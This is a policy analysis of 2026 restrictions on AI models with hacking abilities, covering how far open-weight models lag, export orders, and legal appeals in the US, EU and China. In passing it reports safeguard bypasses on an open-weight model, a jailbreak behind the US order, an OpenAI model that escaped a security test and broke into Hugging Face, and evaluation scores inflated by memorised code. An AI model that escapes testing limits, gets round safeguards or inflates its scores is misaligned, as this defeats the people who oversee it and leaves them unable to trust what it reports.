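Suppose a new model can find 1,200 serious flaws in the software that a country's hospitals, banks and utilities use. The organizations with early access fix 100 a month. Once anyone can download an equivalent model, other defenders join in and the rate rises to 200 a month, but attackers can also find the remaining flaws. Each flaw that stays open for a month while attackers can find it adds one "flaw-month" of exposure.

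If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, defenders need six months to fix all 1,200 flaws. An average of 600 flaws are open over those months, so the exposure is 3,600 flaw-months. If defenders get a head start of T months, up to 12, then 1,200 − 100T flaws remain at general release, and the exposure is (1,200 − 100T)² ÷ 400 flaw-months.

| Head start | Flaws fixed before attackers catch up | Flaws left | Exposure in flaw-months |
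|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Two weeks | 50 | 1,150 | 3,306 |
| 4 months | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 7 months | 700 | 500 | 625 |
| 12 months | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |

A four-month head start cuts the exposure by more than half, but would cut it by just 7% if the early users fixed only 10 flaws a month.

A restriction can also do harm. If attackers have a substitute from the first day and the restriction still keeps the other defenders out, only the early users fix flaws. They take a year to do it, which doubles the exposure to 7,200 flaw-months.

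### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without an account, keep it after the developer withdraws it, and train it to stop refusing requests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, notes that users who host a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

In January 2025, Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but Italians could still download the model's weights, according to CEPS. CEPS wants the EU to put duties on platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Those duties might stop a casual user, but copies also spread through mirror sites and file-sharing networks.

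The size of open-weight models is a modest obstacle to attackers. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, has about 750 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop. Most attackers would have to rent servers to run it, but they could afford to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for two closed Claude models.

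### How close the substitutes are

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, first released GLM-5.2 to paying users on June 13, the day after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's two strongest models. It published the model's weights three days later. *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, then reported that GLM-5.2 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Code at finding security flaws.

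The test was much narrower than its title suggests. It covered one kind of flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user may see a record, so someone can read a stranger's data by changing the ID number in a request. On Semgrep's score, which balances false alarms against missed flaws, GLM-5.2 got 39%, while Claude Code got 37% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% with the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The models ran inside different software, and Semgrep cautions that this was "one task, one dataset, one run". No model had to write an exploit, and Mythos was not in the comparison. The result shows that a free model can compete at one useful security task, but not that it could replace the models the US government had just restricted.

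AISI's tests are better evidence. For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has few tests of this kind. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

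AISI warned in July that these results could not be used to predict whether open models would match the jump Mythos Preview had made in April. The next month, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close. In Anthropic's own comparison, reported in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In another test, GLM-5.3 fully hijacked a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%.

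Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14 and its weights two weeks later, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, CEPS's pessimistic scenario was that an open model equivalent to Mythos would appear within 18 months. By Anthropic's measures, GLM-5.3 is equivalent, and its weights came out about ten weeks later.

GLM-5.3 was still well behind the newer Mythos 5 at building exploits, scoring 54.4% on a test where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to Z.ai's own figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The two models were about level at finding flaws, with 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5.

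Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result for an open-weight model in Irregular's tests.

Irregular also found that a model's memory can make scores for finding flaws unreliable. It planted flaws in open-source code, and in about 80% of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on its memory of the code. A model that remembers the original can spot a change without understanding much about security. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the problem may distort the scores more than the gap between GLM-5.3 and closed models.

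### Measuring the lag

Ferren puts China's leading models three to eight months behind the American ones, but does not explain how the gap was measured. Other estimates have a stated method. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on general abilities, and in September it tested GLM-5.3 on cyber benchmarks alone. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many cyber benchmarks into one score.

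| Source | Open-weight model | Months behind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | General abilities |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 | Short cyber tasks |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 | Simulated network attacks |
| CAISI, September 2026, in EconoTimes | GLM-5.3 | About 4 | Combined cyber benchmarks |
| Barry, November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI's cyber index |

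The last two estimates concern the same model, and the choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI notes that the best models score close to the maximum on many older cyber benchmarks, which hides the gaps between them. Newer tests of exploit building show those gaps. GLM-5.3 is weakest at building exploits, so an index that gives those tests more weight will put it further behind.

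These figures are mostly for models that anyone can download. The Chinese state could get a domestic model earlier, before its developer releases it. An American restriction therefore probably delays Chinese intelligence agencies less than it delays a criminal who has to wait for the weights to be published.

If the lag stays between four and seven months, a downloadable equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, would appear between March and June 2027. The lag could also grow. In *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, said that China lacks the advanced chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. GLM-5.3 came out two months later, and Z.ai attributes all of its gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model (*GLM-5.3*). Further training usually takes less computing power than building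 a new base model, so a chip shortage may slow it less.

American restrictions may lengthen the lag. Ferren wants to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. A company can't collect those answers if it can't use the model. This is a reason to restrict a model even if defenders are slow to fix the flaws it finds.

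### The defenders' objection

Two days after the June 12 order, security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the government to lift it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories that evening. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) counted more than 100 two days later. The signatories included Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, and the computer scientist Paul Vixie.

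According to SC Media, the letter calls models of the Mythos class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories argued that the jailbreak behind the order only allowed a security review of code, which GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi could also do. They concluded that the order had deprived defenders of the best models and done little to limit attackers.

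They were right about the jailbreak, if Anthropic's tests with other models are reliable. Their broader claim is weaker. The ability to find flaws was already common in June, and Axios noted that researchers could find many of the same bugs without Mythos. But the ability to build exploits was much rarer. Epoch AI's index shows a big jump with Mythos Preview, which no open-weight model came near until August, so in June an attacker who wanted working exploits had no downloadable substitute.

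Brian Williamson argues more generally, in a commentary for CEPA, that policymakers should assume sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models, so restrictions will at best delay them and at worst leave defenders behind. His main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which the intruder was an OpenAI model that had escaped the limits of a security test. Safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation, and the company got around them by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

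The example shows how defenders can avoid the worst case in the calculation above, where exposure doubles because attackers use a substitute that defenders don't. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2, but a bank whose own rules forbid Chinese models could not, and Williamson complains that Washington discourages open models. His argument is also about what happens "eventually", which allows for a delay long enough to matter.

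Ferren wants as many defenders as possible to have these tools, even if some attackers get them too. But he calls Project Glasswing "a strong start" and supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. He complains that sudden orders waste the months that restrictions were supposed to provide. He suggests that the government pay for access when AI companies no longer want to, and organize testing of open-source projects and industrial control systems.

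### Whether defenders used the time

The usual reply to these critics is that even a short delay gives defenders time to repair critical software. According to Ferren, the White House planned to use a delay this way after Mythos appeared, and Glasswing had the same purpose. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic's researchers, credits Glasswing with giving defenders a head start but concedes that comparable models "have now arrived".

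Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Fixing that many before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out would have required about 2,100 fixes a month from the day Glasswing began. The number of flaws fixed and the number of users who installed the fixes would be far better measures of whether the restriction worked than the number found. Even if the partners had fixed every flaw in their own products, many smaller organizations would have remained exposed, since probably no one was checking a hospital's old booking system, for example.

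Little public evidence comes from actual attacks. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that on October 6, more than a month after the model's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that the danger was smaller than Anthropic suggested, but a month is short, and victims rarely learn which model an intruder used. It could also mean that Glasswing's repairs worked.

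### China's open-weight problem

Chinese developers have won users around the world largely by giving their model weights away, and Shen (2026) describes this as crucial to China's race with the United States. American restrictions make these models more attractive, because a company that has downloaded GLM-5.3 doesn't have to worry that a government will switch it off. Ferren writes that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other leaders that the June order showed the danger of relying on American models.

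An attacker in Guangzhou can download the same model file, and China's real-name and registration rules do not cover a model he runs at home.

Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access first and holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. When Z.ai announced the model, it launched a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limit with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

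Two weeks is very little time to fix software, and in the calculation above it reduces exposure by about 8%. Fasano and colleagues also bypassed the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's test supports this result, since the released model refused none of the attack tasks.

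Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen in July that China might come to see the strongest models as too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Wagner's comments suggest a milder outcome, in which developers keep publishing weights but manage the risks better. He sees the delay as a sign that Chinese practice is becoming more sophisticated.

Official policy has so far stayed closer to the outcome Wagner describes. In October, when GLM-5.3 was already available to download, the draft in Announcement No. 48 still exempted technology that is public through open-source release. MiniMax has withheld some of M4's hacking abilities but plans to publish the weights.

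A ban on new releases would also have limited effect inside China. It would not recall GLM-5.3, and Chinese criminals could still download open models from other countries. Beijing would give up foreign users only to delay attackers' access to the capability, and the length of that delay would depend partly on what foreign developers published.

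## Legal limits, appeal and political use under the three systems

Three penetration testers, all with their clients' permission, want a model to write working exploits. One works for a small firm in Hangzhou, one in Boston alongside a German colleague on a work visa, and one in Munich. They ask on June 15, 2026, and again in early December.

On June 15, nobody at the Boston firm could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 because Anthropic had switched it off for everyone. Under the Commerce Department's order of three days earlier, the American tester needed no license, but her German colleague and the tester in Munich did, and Anthropic, as the exporter, would have had to request it. No European authority had a say. Z.ai had begun selling access to GLM-5.2 two days earlier and put the weights online the next day, after which the Hangzhou tester needed nobody's consent to use it. The others could download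 it too, but it was months behind Mythos.

By December the Boston firm can apply for Red Team Access, Anthropic's tier for developing exploits. By default, Anthropic's program covers only internal use, such as security work on the applicant's own code. External use requires a separate application, which a firm that tests its clients' networks would probably also need to file. The German colleague no longer needs a license and can be one of the firm's approved users. The Munich firm makes the same application, but Anthropic also considers the applicant's legal environment. In Hangzhou, one option is the fuller version of MiniMax's M4, but MiniMax reserves it for "compliant domestic research institutions", which probably do not include commercial testing firms.

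| Tester | Who has to agree | Test | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, June | Z.ai for an account, nobody for a download | Identity check at sign-up | Download the weights |
| Boston, June | Nobody can, since Mythos 5 is off | None | Try another developer's model |
| German colleague, June | Commerce, then Anthropic | Nationality | Anthropic can appeal inside Commerce or sue on narrow grounds |
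| Munich, June | Commerce, then Anthropic | Nationality | The same, with no European remedy |
| Hangzhou, December | MiniMax | Being a "compliant" domestic research institution | No published appeal, but GLM-5.3 is free to download |
| Boston and German colleague, December | Anthropic | The firm's credentials and staff checks | Reapply after seven days |
| Munich, December | Anthropic | The same, plus location | Reapply after seven days, or try a narrow claim under EU law |

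If either Western firm wanted to test power grids, it would need Anthropic's top tier, and American officials would join the review.

In December a company makes the main decision in every city, so laws that limit governments do little for a refused tester. The companies' own procedures vary. OpenAI's verification "does not support retries or appeals", according to a reply signed "Smith" in *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on the company's user forum. The applicant in the thread had tried four or five times because the page kept offering another attempt, and suspected a software fault. Without an appeal, an applicant cannot easily find out whether a refusal was a decision or the result of a bug.

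### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so the Boston tester has no free speech claim against Anthropic. A developer might have one if officials blocked its model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider which parts of a model the amendment would protect.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, because people write and discuss them. They rely mainly on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish his encryption program. Two courts sided with him, but the case ended without a binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not cover model weights, which they compare to object code because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. They expect it to cover a model's answers as speech by the person using the model,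 partly because listeners also have rights. Judges may protect less than they expect. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's answers as speech.

An exploit is a hard case because it is both text and a working tool. Courts have often upheld limits on what a program does even when they accepted that its code was speech. In 2001, for example, an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. By that reasoning, the government could more easily stop a model from writing an exploit than from explaining a flaw in plain English.

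American law sets an especially high bar for prior restraint, which means forbidding speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing secret documents about the Vietnam War. The test associated with that case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would have to pass this test. They expect a licensing requirement for releasing a model or selling API access to face an easier test, as other permit systems do. The government would have to set clear standards, decide promptly and justify any refusal, and applicants would need access to a court.

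The federal review of frontier models would do badly by these criteria if it were mandatory. Thirty days is fairly prompt, but the threshold is classified and the executive order gives developers no rights they can enforce in court. A judge could excuse these faults if he or she decided that model weights are not speech, or that the review concerns what a model does rather than what it expresses.

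Mark and Scher also think a well-drafted license could survive the strictest test that courts apply to limits on speech. They rely on a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training for terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof of an imminent attack. In September 2025, they noted that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. Models have since broken into a hardened test network, so the government's argument is stronger, at least for hacking.

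Because the review is voluntary, a developer challenging it would have to argue that officials had coerced the company. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not threaten a company to suppress someone else's speech. That year it also dismissed a case brought by two states and several social media users because they could not show that officials, rather than the platforms, had caused the removal of particular posts. A bank left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have the same difficulty showing that officials, rather than the developer, had caused its exclusion. The government refuses to release the messages that might prove this.

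### Authority from Congress and review in court

An American agency also needs a law that authorizes it to act. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency can decide a matter of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI models would need new legislation.

The Commerce Department could at least cite the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis for the June 12 order. Rozenshtein considers that basis plausible, but he calls the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a security risk legally dubious.

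Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company and Anthropic customer, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its platform, and argued that the order went beyond what the Act allows.

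The Harvard Law Review essay gives some support to Legion's side. BIS, the Commerce agency in charge of export controls, wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. Legion's argument that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from certain controls, looks weaker. That protection belongs to a law on emergency economic powers, which Commerce had not relied on.

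Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The dispute therefore did not settle whether using a model can be an export.

Companies have limited grounds for challenging US export-control decisions in court. Congress exempted most of these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which courts normally strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but this is much harder to show. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the department's blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a textile company accused of using forced labor, because the company was unlikely to meet that standard.

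A company can also appeal within the Commerce Department, to the under secretary who runs BIS. In June that would have been awkward, because his boss, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had signed the letter.

### The provider's rights in Europe

EU law gives model providers fairly strong protection against the European Commission. Under the principle of proportionality, the Commission may not do more than its aim requires. If it asked Ostrel, the imaginary developer, to withdraw a model from the whole EU, Ostrel could argue that stricter vetting of its customers would be enough. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to conduct a business.

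Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights that EU product law gives other companies. When the Commission takes a measure against a provider, it must state its grounds and explain how the provider can challenge the measure. Before acting, it must give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though in urgent cases it can hear the provider afterwards. Before imposing a fine, it must send its preliminary findings and let the provider reply.

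Ostrel could then sue in the EU's General Court within two months, and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Suing does not suspend the measure, so Ostrel would have to ask separately for a temporary order if it wanted to keep selling the model in the meantime.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, but EU courts hear challenges only to acts with legal effects, so it is uncertain whether Ostrel could challenge a request in court. Ostrel would have a good argument that a request has legal effects, because the Commission can fine it for ignoring one.

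The tester in Munich has no such protection. If Anthropic turns her firm down, there is no decision by an EU institution for her to challenge. If the Commission restricted a model and she lost access, she would normally have to show that the decision concerned her "directly and individually" in order to challenge it. Since 1963 the Court of Justice has read "individually" to mean that something must set the applicant apart from everyone else affected. Being one of thousands of customers would not meet that test.

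She could try other laws. If software alone rejected her identity papers, EU data protection law might entitle her to have a person review the decision. Competition law can force a dominant company to supply a customer, but only in exceptional cases, and she would struggle to show that one model was indispensable while several developers sell similar ones. A free speech claim in an American court would probably fail too, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

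### Remedies on paper in China

A Chinese company that fails to get its chatbot registered can, on paper, ask for administrative reconsideration within 60 days or sue the agency, generally within six months. If a national agency made the decision, that same agency reconsiders it. In court, the agency must prove that it acted lawfully. Judges can annul a decision that lacks evidence, misapplies the law, follows faulty procedure, abuses power or is clearly improper.

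In some ways, this is more recourse than an American company has against an export-control letter. The two countries' rules are more alike on export licenses. Under China's 2020 Export Control Law, a company refused a license can seek reconsideration, but the result is final and no court reviews it. The October draft on AI technology rests on a different law, so that limit on appeals would not automatically apply to it.

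The company might have a good legal argument. The 2022 rules on algorithms, which chatbot providers must follow under the rules on generative AI, require officials to accept a complete filing within 30 working days and to give reasons if a filing is incomplete. Read literally, these rules do not let officials refuse a complete filing because of the chatbot's answers. In practice, officials test the service and can withhold registration until they are satisfied. They may consider matters as vague as harm to the national image, which would be hard for a company to disprove.

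A company also faces practical obstacles to an appeal. Officials can keep asking for changes without formally refusing, which leaves the company without a clear decision to contest. It will also need the same officials' approval for its next product. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a Party commission. The public lists include only accepted services, so they do not show whether any company has challenged a refusal.

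The tester in Hangzhou cannot seek reconsideration of MiniMax's refusal or bring an administrative lawsuit over it, because MiniMax is not a government agency. The rules on generative AI let users complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the law, but MiniMax does not break those rules by choosing its customers.

### The fear of political use

Political control is part of the Chinese system's declared purpose, so critics do not have to prove that officials abuse it for political ends. The rules require a chatbot's output to uphold "core socialist values", so a model that defenders badly need could fail to reach the public because of its answers about Chinese history. Mark and Scher give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which responded to questions about the Tiananmen protests by suggesting another subject. They contrast this with testing whether a model gives instructions for a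 bioweapon, which they consider closer to regulating conduct than speech.

The official reply is in the first article of the 2023 measures, whose stated purpose is to promote the healthy development of generative AI while protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. This treats political content as one security matter among others, which is what the critics object to.

Some Americans fear that the United States is moving in the same direction. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, a commentary for the James Madison Institute, a free-market research group in Florida, Loesel (2026) says that China's registration rule began as a light requirement and became a form of licensing. He warns that an American administration might first ask for safeguards against cyber weapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

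The Chinese history supports Loesel less than he suggests. The 2022 rules already singled out services that could influence public opinion, so the political purpose was there from the start. His other argument, that an official who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, does not depend on the Chinese example. He would keep government testing voluntary to avoid this, but officials got OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 through a voluntary arrangement, so making testing voluntary may not be enough.

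Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June executive order as part of a wider pattern, in which the administration controls access to something valuable and uses that control to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The order does not define the "trusted partners" who get early access. According to the essay, the largest developers are likely to benefit because they can help write the rules and keep smaller rivals out. It also reports that a law firm was already advising clients to approach agencies early and position themselves for selection.

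The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that some AI developers made large donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. These donations show that companies have an opportunity to buy favor, but not that any official traded a decision for money.

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) calls the result a "shadow AI policy". In it, a White House spokesperson says the aim is stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. A senior official says Lutnick is "fixing a problem". The White House also maintains that companies make their own release decisions.

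### Anthropic as the disputed example

Critics most often cite the administration's treatment of Anthropic, which began months before the export-control order. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's terms for defense customers already permitted offensive cyber operations, so hacking was not in dispute.

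On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, writing that the company had tried to dictate how the military fights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of its three actions. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The judge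 accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but not that it may punish a critic with a wider boycott.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block military uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority did not require a company to have a bad motive to be a risk. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company campaigned publicly on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or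 risk the same label.

The second ruling leaves the California judgment in place, because the law there defines a supply chain risk more narrowly. But the judges disagree about the government's motive. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

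The June 12 order is harder to link to the same quarrel. The digital rights group EFF presents it as a further step in a "war on Anthropic". Hegseth gave that reading some support by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

The Brennan Center reports that the administration's allies deny the feud with the Pentagon played a role, and David Sacks gives a security reason for the controls in his account of the jailbreak. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, and that same month officials asked for restrictions from OpenAI, which had no comparable feud.

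On this evidence, retaliation for speech is a serious possible explanation for the February ban but a weaker one for the June order. Still, in June a company that resisted officials lost its product for weeks, while one that cooperated got a negotiated launch. A government could treat companies this way purely for security reasons, but the same method would also work for political purposes.

The Cato Institute (2026) and the Brennan Center, one libertarian and the other liberal, both want Congress to set the rules. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A statute could supply the published criteria and the appeal that the June letter lacked, but its effect would depend heavily on its wording. Congress wrote the law behind the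 September ruling, and much of that case depended on how broadly the judges read the word "manipulate".

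## Whether security pressure leads all states to the same restrictions

In 2026 the United States began reviewing frontier models before release, the European Commission gained the power to have them withdrawn from the market, and China drafted export controls on AI hacking technology. All three governments fear models that could, for example, break into a power company, and they share some techniques for restricting access. But they restrict different people, partly for different reasons, and the EU does not select users at all. The evidence therefore does not support the stronger claim that the danger leaves governments little choice but to restrict access in the same way, whatever they believe about markets or free speech.

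### What it means for policies to converge

Policy convergence is the process of different countries' policies becoming more similar over time. Bennett (1991) came to the subject from data protection law, where Europe and the United States had adopted similar legal remedies. In *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, Bennett distinguished a policy's goals, content, instruments, outcomes and style, because countries can become more alike in some of these while still differing in others.

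Access restrictions can be compared by goal, instrument, procedure and effect. Suppose two countries both want to keep thieves away from models that write exploits, and both make users prove their identity. They share a goal and an instrument. Their procedures differ if in one country a company checks the documents and lets refused applicants try again after a week, while in the other the police check them and never explain a refusal. The effect could still be the same if, in both countries, hospital engineers get access and anonymous customers don't.

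Whether policies appear to converge can depend on what is compared, as Pollitt (2001) found in research on public administration reforms. In their comparison of AI rules, Graylin and Rosenwasser treat three different requirements as review of frontier models before release. China tests mostly political and social content, the United States tests hacking ability, and the EU requires developers to assess risks themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser mark this review as "enforced" in China and "phasing in" in the United States and the EU, which makes the three requirements look like stages of one policy.

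*Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) counts only the policies that governments adopt, because a policy's effects also depend on many other factors. By that standard, the similarity between MiniMax's restricted edition of M4 and Anthropic's tiers is policy convergence only if governments require or back them.

Holzinger and Knill measure convergence by how much the spread between countries shrinks. Suppose three countries make developers wait 0, 30 and 90 days before releasing a model. The average is 40 days, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 37. If they change to 30, 45 and 60 days, the average rises to 45 and the standard deviation falls to about 12, so the policies have converged. If each country instead adds 30 days to its original wait, all three are stricter but as far apart as before. Tighter control over AI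 by several governments is therefore not, by itself, evidence of convergence.

### The argument from security

The case for convergence rests on five premises:

1. One person with an offensive-capable model can do harm that used to take a state.
2. Every government wants to prevent that harm on its own territory.
3. Restricting access reduces the risk at a cost that governments can bear.
4. Governments can enforce the restriction.
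5. Democratic and authoritarian governments would make the same choice.

The best support for the claim about harm is AISI's December test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network, though no security team was watching it. The median cost was $168, which a petty criminal could afford. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware released by Russian military intelligence in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage, and nobody has shown one person with a model doing anything on that scale. But the argument depends only on governments believing in the danger, and they seem to. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that at the May summit in Beijing the two delegations discussed a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models.

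Governments also say that they want to prevent such harm. China's commerce ministry gave "preventing misuse and abuse" as one aim of its October draft, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). But governments have other aims too, and sometimes these matter more to them. During the May summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping America's lead over China was "of utmost importance" and that he did not want to stifle innovation. Intelligence agencies want capable models for their own operations. A government may also tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners, as Western officials have long accused Russia of doing with ransomware gangs. The premise is probably true, but it does not show how much a government will give up for safety.

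Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that China has shown that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. More than 700 generative AI models had completed registration by the end of 2025. However, registration hardly deals with hacking, so this is weak evidence about how much keeping hacking abilities from most users would slow the industry.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also describe how the June 12 order against Anthropic harmed the United States. The day after the order, Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model with borderless access, and the Japanese developer Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser published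 these figures less than three weeks after the order, so the order can explain very little of the rise. Most of these harms also come from excluding foreigners. Vetting domestic users could do much less harm, though it might still hurt the freelancers and small firms it shuts out.

Enforcement is easiest when the model stays on the provider's computers and the provider depends on the government's goodwill. American officials got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 for 13 days just by asking, but they could do nothing about a model that people had already downloaded. The European Commission, by contrast, spent five months negotiating one agency's access to Mythos 5. The premise that security pressure leads states to the same restrictions holds mainly for governments with a frontier developer at home, and only while attackers have no good open-weight substitute.

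The American record gives some support to the idea that regime type makes no difference. A democratic government barred foreigners from two models by private letter, kept its review framework secret and cleared a developer's early customers one by one. But a Chinese chatbot must satisfy officials about "core socialist values" before its launch, whereas an American agency that made a launch depend on a model's political answers would probably lose in court. Regime type seems to matter a lot for what a government may restrict and what a refused company can do about it, but less for whether officials step in when they are alarmed.

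Even if all five premises were true, states could still adopt different restrictions. Holzinger and Knill compare governments facing a common problem to people who open their umbrellas when it rains, but some people wear a raincoat or stay at home instead. A government worried about AI attacks could vet users, have developers remove the dangerous abilities, delay releases while defenders fix flaws, or spend its money on defence. The argument also requires that one of these options clearly works best, which nobody has shown.

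### Other reasons for similar rules

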